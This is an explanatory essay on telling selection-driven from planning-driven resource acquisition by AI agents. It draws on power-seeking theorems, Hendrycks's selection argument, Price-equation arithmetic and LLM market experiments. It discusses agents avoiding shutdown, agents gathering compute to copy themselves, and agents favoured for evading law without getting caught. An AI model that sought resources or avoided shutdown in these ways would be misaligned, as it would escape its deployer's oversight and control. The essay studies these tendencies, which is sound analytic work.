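# How to tell whether AI systems gather resources through selection or through planning

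## Two explanations for AI systems that gather resources

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task on its own over many steps. To do this it needs resources, which can include computing power, money, data, permissions and access to other computer systems. Resource acquisition means gaining any of these, and it can be measured for a single agent or a whole population of agents. Two different processes, selection and planning, can cause it, and they can look the same from the outside.

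Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in January, and the average agent uses 15 units of computing power a day. By December the company runs 2,000 agents, and the average has reached 17.5 units. Why did the average rise?

Perhaps the agents differed from the start. Some versions used more computing power and did slightly better work with it, and the staff chose those versions as templates for new agents. After a year, they outnumbered the versions that used less, though no agent had planned this. This is selection-driven acquisition, a rise in resource use that occurs because versions that acquire more resources are copied more often, or stay in service longer, than others.

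Or perhaps individual agents worked out that computing power helps them finish their tasks and got more of it, for example by requesting larger quotas. This is optimization-driven acquisition, in which a system chooses to gather resources because they help it reach a goal. It requires the agent to have an acquisitive plan, meaning that the agent represents gathering resources as a step towards something else and acts on that representation.

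The difference matters for stopping the rise. The company could halt selection by changing how it chooses templates. But that would do little about an agent that plans to gather resources, because it will keep gathering computing power even if nobody copies it again.

### Rival explanations

Investigators have to rule out four more ordinary explanations before the choice between selection and planning means much. The most ordinary is that the deployer, the person or firm that chooses, configures and runs the agents, gave them more resources. If the deployer raised every quota in June because prices fell, usage jumps in June in all versions at once, and the configuration records show the quota increase.

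Chance alone could produce this rise. Suppose half the January fleet uses 10 units a day and the other half uses 20, for an average of 15. The company needs 1,000 new agents, and an engineer tosses a coin to decide which version to clone. If the engineer clones the 20-unit version, the December fleet has 500 agents at 10 units and 1,500 at 20, for an average of 17.5. Half of all companies that did this would see the same rise, even though resource use had no influence on the choice. Ruling out chance requires a neutral control, which is a comparison population with the same copying and variation, but in which success does not affect which versions are copied. Many runs of such a population show how much the average changes by chance.

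A neutral control also reveals mutation bias, the tendency of the rewriting process itself to push a trait in one direction. If engineers or the agents themselves often add a check or a tool call when they revise the prompts but seldom remove one, usage gradually rises over the generations, even when each version leaves exactly one successor.

Agents can also pick up a behaviour by imitation. For example, one agent notes in a shared log that it solved a problem by launching ten searches in parallel, and others start doing the same. This is horizontal spread, in which a behaviour passes between existing systems through messages or copying, rather than from parent to descendant. It could reach a whole fleet in an afternoon, which would make it as fast as planning, although the agents that copy the behaviour don't need to understand why it works.

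### Selection and its three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when selection operates. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and a parent's contribution to future generations correlates with that of its offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection, but also offers two new formulations of it in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). The principles do not refer to genes, so they also apply to software.

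Variation is common among AI agents. Two agents may have different weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), or share the same weights but differ in prompt, memory or tools. Heredity arises because new systems are made by copying and modifying earlier ones, forming a chain called a lineage. The last condition, unequal copying, means that versions differ in copying rate, which is the number of successors a version leaves per generation, counting its own survival. Biologists call this fitness. The copying rate depends on a copying rule, meaning whatever determines which versions are copied, kept or dropped. This may be a market, a benchmark score or an engineer's taste.

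Lewontin's 1970 conditions require fitness to be heritable. For selection to increase resource acquisition, the tendency to acquire resources must be heritable too. If the company makes a hundred copies of the agent that acquires the most resources, but resets each copy to the default quota and prompt, that agent has a high copying rate, but its successors use no more resources than other agents' successors.

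In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, makes the fullest case that selection will shape AI for the worse. He begins by arguing that AI populations will meet all three conditions for selection. There will be many AI systems because users need different things. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because developers customise old versions and reuse architectures and datasets that worked before, even when they train a model from scratch. And some systems will spread further than others, as successful products do.

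The second half of the argument is that selection under competition favours selfishness. A selfish system, in this technical sense, behaves in ways that propagate its own information, often at the expense of others. It need not intend to do this, just as a parasitic fluke doesn't. Hendrycks imagines firms deploying agents under constraints of varying strictness. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to outperform the first, and rivals will adopt it. Firms that loosen constraints or hand decisions to AI gain ground on firms that don't. Selection could also work quickly, because its effect depends on the number of generations, and AI systems might pass through many in minutes.

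If AI systems meet the three conditions, some traits will spread, but the conditions don't determine which ones. Hendrycks's list of traits likely to help an AI system propagate starts with being useful to its user. Whether gathering resources also helps depends on how versions are chosen for copying. If extra computing power produces visibly better results and someone other than the deployer pays for it, versions that acquire more of it should spread. A deployer who pays for every unit may instead favor versions that use less. Hendrycks acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart the competition that the argument relies on.

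Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of heredity. That is reasonable for establishing whether selection can operate at all, but it groups descent with horizontal spread, even though the two leave different evidence. His account also combines selection with planning, because the systems that selection favors often use their intelligence to gain power. So even if Hendrycks is right about where AI populations are heading, his argument doesn't settle whether any given system in them plans to acquire resources.

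### Optimization and instrumental convergence

The argument for expecting such plans predates the systems it concerns. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, which means that many different final goals make the same means useful. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, more computers could help both a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and a machine whose goal is to paint a logo on the moon.

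In a small example, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a single end state, A, where the agent stays permanently. The other leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three end states, B, C and D. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we draw a value for each end state independently from one continuous distribution. The junction is the better choice if B, C or D has the highest value. Each of the four states is equally likely to have it, so the junction is better with probability 3/4, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 99 end states behind the junction, the probability would be 99/100.

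The same point holds without probabilities. Any four different values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. A gets the highest value in 6 of them, and going to the junction is the better choice in the other 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results of this type for a much wider class of problems. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and each state carries a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much later rewards count. The power of a state *s* is then, roughly, how well a perfect agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

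$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from *s* onwards. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, an inescapable dead end has power 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two such dead ends has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

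The theorems compare actions by the futures they leave open. If one action's futures contain a relabelled copy of another's, then, under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. The count of 18 against 6 is an example. Turner and colleagues applied this result to shutdown, which models often represent as a single state with no exit. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid that state. In Pac-Man, this means avoiding the ghosts, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

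Turner and colleagues discuss resources only at the end of their paper. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents in the environment.

### What the theorems leave unshown about trained systems

Most objections stem from the fact that real AI systems do not get their values at random. Suppose the company in the example above successfully trains its agent to close a customer's request and stop. A now always has the highest value, so the probability of choosing the junction falls from 3/4 to zero, even though the junction still leads to three end states.

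The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that the model of Turner and colleagues includes neither value learning nor a training environment, so the count of reshuffled rewards is weak evidence about which values a trained system could easily have had. Similarly, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not have that preference by luck, and listing other crimes the person might have committed does not make any of them more likely. Thorstad also argues against counting states by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, then by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. So either people can pacify dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland, or counting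 states is a poor guide to behaviour.

However, Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that takes a few extra units of computing power falls far short of that, and Thorstad grants that most people pursue money some of the time. The criticism removes a reason to expect that agents will plan to acquire resources by default, but it gives no reason to think that a particular agent has no such plan.

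In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Gallow shows that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave it more choices later. If it is offered a prize each day for many days and can take only one, it will very probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait. But having more choices later is different from having more resources, or even from surviving. If the agent must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that leads to another such offer if it lives, the same bias makes it more likely to choose the roulette.

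Gallow also points out that a thing can be useful to have and still not be worth the effort of pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few of them try to become billionaires. In the fork example, suppose the four values are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.25 from the agent's payoff for taking the road to the junction lowers the chance that the junction is the better choice from 75% to about 50%.

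In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that AI agents will seek power. He treats a position as more powerful when it lets an agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position widens this range in every direction, practically any agent that maximises expected utility will prefer it. Money, energy and computing power might come close to doing this, though Tarsney warns that this involves quite a bit of idealization. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases we can't use a ranking by power to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones. Power-seeking becomes more predictable again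 when an agent could gain near-absolute power.

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they model agents differently. Gallow lets the agent care about its own actions, so a machine calculating pi might prefer not to stop and gather hardware. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and Tarsney concedes that the strongest version of the result would not hold if agents were averse to power-seeking. Which assumption fits a trained language model is an empirical question, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

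Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorems, has become less enthusiastic about them too. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier post on the same work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. By then, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had published *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which drops the assumption of perfect agents and covers any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different targets, including some learned ones. This brings the mathematics closer to trained systems, but it still describes a tendency across many possible targets, so the company cannot use it to determine whether the agents in its December fleet planned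 anything.

### More per system, or more systems

A population's total resource use is the number of systems multiplied by the average use of each, and either can change without the other. The January fleet had 500 agents using 10 units a day each and 500 using 20, for a total of 15,000 units a day and an average of 15. If the company doubles both groups, the total rises to 30,000 and the average stays at 15. If it instead adds 1,000 agents that each use 20 units, the total rises to 35,000 and the average to 17.5.

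No agent changed its behaviour in either case. The thrifty version still uses 10 units and the hungry one 20. Selection can therefore raise both total and average resource use without any agent using more than before. It can also raise the total without raising the average. If the company's agents beat a competitor's agents that use the same amount each, the company's fleet grows but its use per agent stays the same. With planning, each existing agent starts to use more, so the total rises even if the fleet never grows.

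A report that "AI agents used twice as much computing power this year" is nearly useless for telling selection from planning. Researchers need figures for each system and version, and a record of which version descends from which. They can then use the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology, to split a change in the average into a part due to some systems being copied more than others and a part due to differences between parents and their successors.

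### Contrasting predictions

Experiments can distinguish the two mechanisms in their pure forms. Selection acts over generations, so an experimenter should count rounds of copying rather than elapsed time. A planning agent can start gathering resources within a single run, as soon as it finds that they would help. To separate the effects of usefulness and copying, the experimenter can make resources useless for the task while still copying whichever versions hold the most, or make resources useful without favoring those versions. Trained systems will not always fit one explanation, partly because training is itself a form of selection and can produce either a blind habit or a plan.

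| | Selection-driven acquisition | Optimization-driven acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rises over generations, no faster than versions replace one another | Can rise within one system's run, once it finds that resources help |
| Dependence on copying | Stops when success no longer affects which versions leave copies | Continues with no copying at all |
| Dependence on usefulness | Continues when resources help no goal, so long as they still bring more copies | Falls when resources stop helping the goal and the system can tell |
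| Plans | Needs none in any system | Needs an acquisitive plan that guides what the system does |

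## Separating change between lineages from change within them

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, splits a change in a population's average into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to differences between parents and their successors. Demographers use the same kind of split, as Frank (2026) points out in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*. A country's death rate can rise because people of each age have become more likely to die, or because the population has aged while the risk at each age has stayed the same. Similarly, a fleet of AI agents can use more computing power because individual agents have changed or because the mix of agents has.

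### The equation and where it comes from

Take a fleet of $N$ systems at the start of some period, numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$. For each system:

- $z_i$ is its resource use at the start, for example in units of computing power a day
- $w_i$ is its copying rate, the number of successors it has at the end of the period, including itself if it is still running
- $z'_i$ is the average resource use of those successors
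- $\Delta z_i = z'_i - z_i$ is the difference between the successors and their parent

A bar marks an average across the fleet, so $\bar z$ is the average use at the start, $\bar w$ is the average copying rate and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in average use by the end. The equation is

$$\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{selection term}}+\underbrace{\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{transmission term}}$$

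The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive when systems that use more also tend to leave more successors. E means the average over the *N* starting systems.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation by way of an intermediate population, after copying but before any change. Suppose every successor already exists and is still identical to its parent. System *i* then accounts for a share $w_i/(N\bar w)$ of the fleet, so the average use at this moment is

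$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,z_i$$

Subtracting $\bar z$ leaves exactly the selection term, because $w_i/\bar w$ averages 1. Now let the successors change. Those of system *i* move from $z_i$ to $z'_i$, which shifts the fleet's average by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta z_i$$

This is the transmission term, and the two steps together make up the whole change.

If selection drives acquisition, the selection term should be positive and the transmission term near zero or negative. If optimization drives it, the transmission term should be positive, and the selection term can be zero. An agent that raises its own use from 15 units to 18 while in service counts as its own successor, so the increase goes into the transmission term. That term also includes the effect of anything else that makes successors differ from their parents, such as a higher quota from the deployer.

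Some agents have no parent in the fleet because the company bought them from outside. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes an extension that adds a third term for these newcomers. If a fifth of the December fleet comes from a new supplier and averages 25 units, while the rest still averages 15, the fleet average rises by 2 units even though both of Price's original terms are zero.

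### Two ways to reach 17.5

A company runs 100 agents. Fifty use 10 units of computing power a day and fifty use 20, so the average is 15. A year later there are again 100 agents, and the average is 17.5.

In the first case, the 10-unit agents leave 0.5 successors each on average and the 20-unit agents leave 1.5, and every successor uses as much as its parent. The new fleet has 25 agents at 10 units and 75 at 20. The average copying rate is 1, so the selection term is simply the covariance:

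$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)=\frac{0.5\times 10+1.5\times 20}{2}-1\times 15=17.5-15=2.5$$

The transmission term is zero, because no successor differs from its parent. The whole rise comes from unequal copying.

In the second case, every agent leaves one successor, and each successor uses 2.5 more units than its parent. Copying rates do not vary, so the covariance is zero, and the transmission term of 2.5 accounts for the whole rise.

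The two fleets have the same average but different members. The second has fifty agents at 22.5 units, a level that no agent had reached before. Selection among the original versions could never produce one. If the copying rates in the first case stayed the same, the average would go from 17.5 to 19 and then to about 19.6, and it would never pass 20. (That forecast rests on an extra assumption about future copying rates. The Price equation only describes a change that has already happened.)

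### Successors that only partly take after their parents

Some of an agent's resource use comes from things its successors will not share, such as the workload it happened to get. Suppose the copying rates are again 0.5 and 1.5, but successors keep only 40% of their parents' distance from the average. A 20-unit parent is 5 units above average, so its successors are 2 units above average and use 17. The successors of a 10-unit parent use 13. The new fleet has 25 agents at 13 and 75 at 17, for an average of 16.

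The selection term is still 2.5, because it depends only on the parents' use and how many successors they left. The transmission term is now negative:

$$\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)=\frac{0.5\times 3+1.5\times(-3)}{2}=-1.5$$

Animal and plant breeders have a shortcut for this, the breeder's equation:

$$R=h^2S$$

The selection differential, *S*, is the average of the parents, weighted by how many successors each leaves, minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and the response, *R*, is the change in the average in the next generation. Here *S* is 2.5 and $h^2$ is 0.4, so their product, *R*, is 1, which matches the rise from 15 to 16. Frank derives the breeder's equation from Price's equation by assuming that only what successors inherit shifts their average.

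An AI fleet can easily break that assumption. Suppose successors inherit 40% of the advantage as before, but each one also adds 1.5 units because it has worked out that computing power helps with its task. The successors now use 14.5 and 18.5 units, and the fleet's average is 17.5. The selection term is 2.5 and the transmission term is zero, just as they would be under pure selection. The planning doesn't show up in either term because the increase it causes happens to offset the loss from incomplete inheritance.

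A different form of the equation, also in Frank's 2012 paper, reveals it:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z')}{\bar w}+\operatorname{E}(\Delta z)$$

The first term now compares copying rates with the successors' resource use instead of the parents', so it counts only the advantage that successors have. The second term averages the changes from parents to successors, regardless of how many successors each system left.

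| Case | New average | Selection term | Transmission term | Cov(*w*, *z′*)/*w̄* | E(Δ*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal copying, exact inheritance | 17.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Equal copying, everyone adds 2.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Unequal copying, 40% inheritance | 16 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Unequal copying, 40% inheritance, everyone adds 1.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The second form needs a value of Δ*z* even for systems that left no successors, a drawback that Okasha and Otsuka discuss in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. Price set that value to zero by convention, but other conventions divide the total change differently. For working out causes, Okasha and Otsuka prefer the change that would have occurred if the system had left successors. Biologists can only estimate that change, but an investigator studying software can observe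 it by putting a discarded version through the usual rewriting step.

### Association and cause

Both forms are identities, so they hold for any two populations once someone has recorded which member descends from which. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) argues that the Price equation is valuable because it defines selection for any population. Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team, and Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. But the definition doesn't show why the copying rates differed.

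Newer models might use more computing power and also write better code. If staff copy them for the code, the selection term for computing power is positive even though using more of it didn't cause the copying. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, built a simulation of this. A hidden quality determined how often each possible answer earned a reward, and a second trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 training updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A similar rise in computing use across a company's fleet would still be driven by selection, because the versions that used more left more successors, but making computing power less useful wouldn't stop it.

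A positive selection term is also compatible with planning. Suppose the 20-unit agents gather computing power to launch copies of themselves, and succeed. They leave more successors than the 10-unit agents, and every number is the same as when staff chose the templates. Mutation bias can also produce a positive transmission term without any planning. The split is evidence about the mechanism, and can be strong evidence when an investigator knows who did the copying and the rewriting, but it can't establish the mechanism without that knowledge.

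Even the question of how much of the rise selection caused has no answer until someone specifies a comparison. Okasha and Otsuka compare the actual population with one that differs only in that every member has the same copying rate. In the 40% case above, equal copying would have left the average at 15 instead of 16, so selection made a difference of 1 unit. Exact inheritance would have taken the average to 17.5, so imperfect inheritance made a difference of −1.5. These differences add up to −0.5, rather than the actual rise of 1, because the two causes interact. The agents that left the most successors were also the ones whose successors fell back.

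This comparison assumes that a member's copying rate doesn't affect its trait. Okasha and Otsuka consider that realistic in biology, but it may be false in a company, where staff might give a larger quota to whichever version they copy most. *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* (Glymour, 2026) rejects the approach more broadly. It argues that hidden common causes can make the effects impossible to estimate, that Okasha and Otsuka set this problem aside for simplicity, and that their what-if comparison lacks good support. For AI agents, an experimenter can address part of the problem by assigning quotas at random, which breaks any link between computing power and code quality, and then seeing which agents people copy.

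### Choosing what to count

The same events can count toward the selection term or the transmission term, depending on what the investigator treats as a member of the population. Suppose two firms each run 50 agents, half at 10 units and half at 20. Within each firm, the 10-unit agents leave an average of 0.5 successors each and the 20-unit agents leave 1.5. Both firms keep the same number of agents, and the average in each rises from 15 to 17.5. If the investigator counts each agent as a member, the selection term is 2.5. If the investigator counts each firm's product as one member, the selection term is zero because both products survived equally well, and the transmission term is 2.5 because each product's average rose by that amount.

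Both counts are correct, and the equation can include both. An investigator can split the agents' selection term into selection between firms and average selection within them. Here the part between firms is zero, so customers' choice of firm played no role. If customers had moved from a firm whose agents gather few resources to one whose agents gather many, and each firm had copied all its agents at the same rate, all the selection would be between firms.

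Imitation raises a similar problem. Suppose 25 of the 10-unit agents imitate the 20-unit agents and start using 20 units. If each agent counts as the successor of its earlier self, the transmission term is 2.5. But *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a simulation study of human institutions, counts imitators as descendants of whoever they imitate. That rule moves the 2.5 units into the selection term. To separate imitation from both selection and planning, the records have to include which agent each one imitated as well as which agent it came from.

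The unit can also be much smaller than an agent. Soubki and colleagues apply the equation to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a reward. Their unit is a single prompt-answer pair, and its copying rate is the probability of the answer after a training step divided by its probability before. Because the text of an answer never changes, the transmission term is zero for any trait of the text, and every change in how the model answers counts as selection.

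In one experiment, a small language model solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint from a user. Only correct answers earned a reward. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint in testing. The selection terms, added up over training, closely matched the measured change. But someone who counted models would see one model that had changed its behaviour, and would assign the whole change to transmission. If a model picked up a preference for computing power in training, that change would also count as selection or transmission depending on what was counted.

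Gardner says that any claim about selection involves four things: the unit, the population it belongs to, the trait and the measure of success. A usable report about the company would therefore specify all four. For instance, the unit could be the agent, the population the January fleet, the trait daily computing power, and the measure of success the number of successors each agent had in December. Changing any of these can change the result even if every agent behaves the same way.

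### Chance, mutation bias and the neutral control

Even after the unit is settled, luck can produce a selection term. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, notes that the equation is exact only in hindsight. It uses the number of successors each member actually had, which depends partly on luck. Biologists call the resulting random change in a population "drift".

The size of random drift depends mainly on the size of the population. Suppose each agent in next year's fleet inherits its resource use from a parent picked at random from this year's fleet, where half the agents use 10 units and half use 20. With 100 agents, the average typically moves by about 0.5 units in a generation, and the chance of a rise of 2.5 or more is about 3 in 10 million. With 10 agents, that chance is about 1 in 18. Drift also accumulates, so after ten generations even the fleet of 100 has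 roughly a 1 in 20 chance that its average is at least 2.5 units above where it started.

How much a population of agents can drift depends on the number of independent copying decisions, which can be far smaller than the number of agents. If a company clones two templates a thousand times each, it has made two decisions, and its fleet of 2,000 can drift as much as a population of two.

Real differences in copying also have a different effect in small populations. In one of Rice's examples, one type leaves zero or one successor with equal probability and the other leaves one or two, so their averages are 0.5 and 1.5, as in the company's fleet. If the types use 10 and 20 units respectively, the average would rise by 2.5 in a very large population with equal numbers of each type, and by an expected value of about 2.9 in a population with one member of each. Small populations also tend to shift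 towards types whose number of successors varies less, so a version that is copied steadily can gain on one that is copied erratically at the same average rate.

Gardner explains that the remedy, in principle, is to replace each agent's actual number of successors with its expected number. Nobody can observe the expected number directly, so investigators need a neutral control, which researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in computer simulations, have long used. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a control for Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem. The control shuffles the changes in population size at random among a set of shadow species. The shadow population goes through the same changes in size as the real one, but no species benefits from its own traits.

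The company could do the same by running copies of its January fleet in a test environment, with the same tasks and prompt rewriting. It would remove and clone as many agents as in the real fleet, but choose them by lottery. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind. Suppose that in 200 such runs the average rises by 0.8 units, and almost all the runs end between 0.2 units below the starting point and 1.8 above it. The spread shows how far drift can move the fleet's average. The rise of 0.8 must come from something other than selection, such as mutation bias. Drift and mutation bias together could then account for a rise of 1.5 in the real fleet, but not a rise of 2.5.

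Copying agents at random does not stop them from planning, however, so planning would raise the average in the control runs too. To isolate mutation bias, the company could put prompts through the rewriting step many times without letting any agent work on a task, then measure how much computing power the first and last versions use. If the last versions use more, the rewriting itself pushes use upwards. This is good evidence against planning when an engineer or a fixed script does the rewriting, but weaker evidence when AI systems design their own successors, as they do in Harris's model, because the push could then be part of a plan.

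## Experiments in which selection works without planning

An experimenter can rule out planning by withholding all the information a capable model would need to plan, such as how it earns money and what happens when the money runs out, or by using a model too small to plan. Pilgrim and colleagues withheld the information, while Hintze mostly used tiny models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). Selection changed behaviour a great deal in both studies, but neither shows that it caused a lasting rise in resource use, and it often reduced resource use.

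### A market with hidden rules

In each of 25 rounds, Pilgrim and colleagues gave twenty agents the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. The model wrote the first twenty prompts by rewording a short, plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions.

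Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

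Most of the starting agents were heading for bankruptcy. With a fine of 500 and an income of 100, an agent must get 80% of its answers right to break even, and the first agents got 37% right. They lost about 215 units a round on average, enough to use up their savings in five rounds. In the other market, the first agents wrote 309 tokens per problem and lost about 209 units a round.

The researchers did not tell the agents or the rewriting model about payments, balances or bankruptcy. The agents got no feedback on their answers and kept no memory between rounds. They could reason about the arithmetic, but they had no information they could use to plan how to earn money.

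The study also included a neutral control without money. Each round, the researchers removed two randomly chosen agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round | Founder lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
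| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Every run of the first market ended with higher accuracy and higher token use than any run of the second. Compared with the neutral runs, the first market's rise in accuracy was statistically significant, but its rise in token use was not. The second market's falls in accuracy and token use were both statistically significant.

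The founder lineages, each consisting of the descendants of one of the twenty starting agents, also show selection. The raw counts of lost lineages are a little misleading because chance alone removes many of them. The neutral runs lost about 13 of the 20 by chance, with 48 replacements per run. The market that fined wrong answers lost about 15 with fewer than 19 replacements, so bankruptcies there were concentrated in particular lineages. Eight of the ten runs in which tokens cost money ended with a single founder's descendants, which never happened in the neutral runs.

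Agents inherit prompts written in ordinary English, so anyone can read which instructions spread. Late prompts in the accuracy market contain lines such as "Double-check your calculations". Late prompts in the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about token costs, so it did not add these lines to save money. It produced all kinds of variations, and the wordier agents went bankrupt.

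### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

Agents in the token market earned the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, so its rules did not favour bad arithmetic. Accuracy collapsed anyway because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together through a shared mechanism. A language model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, and each step uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents in the study, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

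The Price equation shows how this works. Suppose half of a population writes 400 tokens and gets 80% of its answers right, and the other half writes 200 tokens and gets 20% right. The copying rate *w* depends only on the number of tokens *t*, according to *w* = 2.5 − 0.005*t*. The wordy agents then leave 0.5 successors each and the terse ones 1.5. For accuracy, *q*, the selection term is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,q)}{\bar w}=-0.005\times\operatorname{Cov}(t,q)=-0.005\times 30=-0.15$$

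The average copying rate is 1, so it drops out. Accuracy falls from 50% to 35% in one generation, even though the formula for who gets copied doesn't include accuracy. If *t* and *q* were uncorrelated, the term would be zero and accuracy would stay at 50%.

The correlation here comes from the model itself, whereas Soubki and colleagues built it into their simulation, in which a trait spread without affecting the reward. It was almost as strong in the neutral runs (0.78), where nothing selected for either trait. So the correlation reappears in each new batch of rewritten prompts, and selection can't easily break it unless some prompt happens to get right answers with little writing.

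Copying agents for their good code can raise a fleet's computing use. Similarly, charging for computing power can leave a deployer with agents that are cheap but useless. This depends on nobody checking the answers, since a customer who noticed that only 10% were correct would presumably go elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues concede that such agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work, but point out that in some fields people can't or don't.

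### Did the market select for using more?

Tokens represent computing power here, so the market that charged for them selected for lower resource use. By the end, its agents used 160 tokens per problem, compared with 383 in the neutral runs.

The market that fined wrong answers is more interesting because tokens were free there and helped agents survive. Token use rose from 312 to 443, but it also rose to 383 in the neutral runs, and the difference between 443 and 383 was not significant (p = 0.212). A randomly chosen market run would have higher token use than a randomly chosen neutral run 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ten runs per condition are too few to tell a tendency of that size from luck.

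Failing to find an effect is weaker than showing that there was none, and the control may have hidden one. The neutral populations replaced two agents a round, while this market replaced 0.74, so the neutral prompts went through about two and a half times as many rewrites. If rewriting tends to make agents wordier, which the neutral runs suggest but don't establish, it would have affected the neutral populations more. A control with the same turnover as the market would be a fairer test.

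The experiment demonstrates selection without planning, but not selection for acquiring resources. An agent that is right 94% of the time gains about 70 units of money a round on average, while the first agents lost 215. But this money was only a score in the researchers' records, which the agents could neither see nor spend. When the copying rule favours profitable agents, profit tends to rise whenever selection works at all. If that counted as acquiring resources, so would any improvement on a benchmark.

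It also used one model and one type of problem, and Pilgrim and colleagues tuned some of the settings in a pilot. They present it as an example of what can happen under simple market rules, not as a measurement of how often that happens.

### Small models with an inherited text

Sonnet 4.6 could have planned if it had known the rules, but most of Hintze's models could not have planned at all. They have about ten thousand to 1.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most learn little beyond a text they inherit from a parent and pass on with occasional copying errors.

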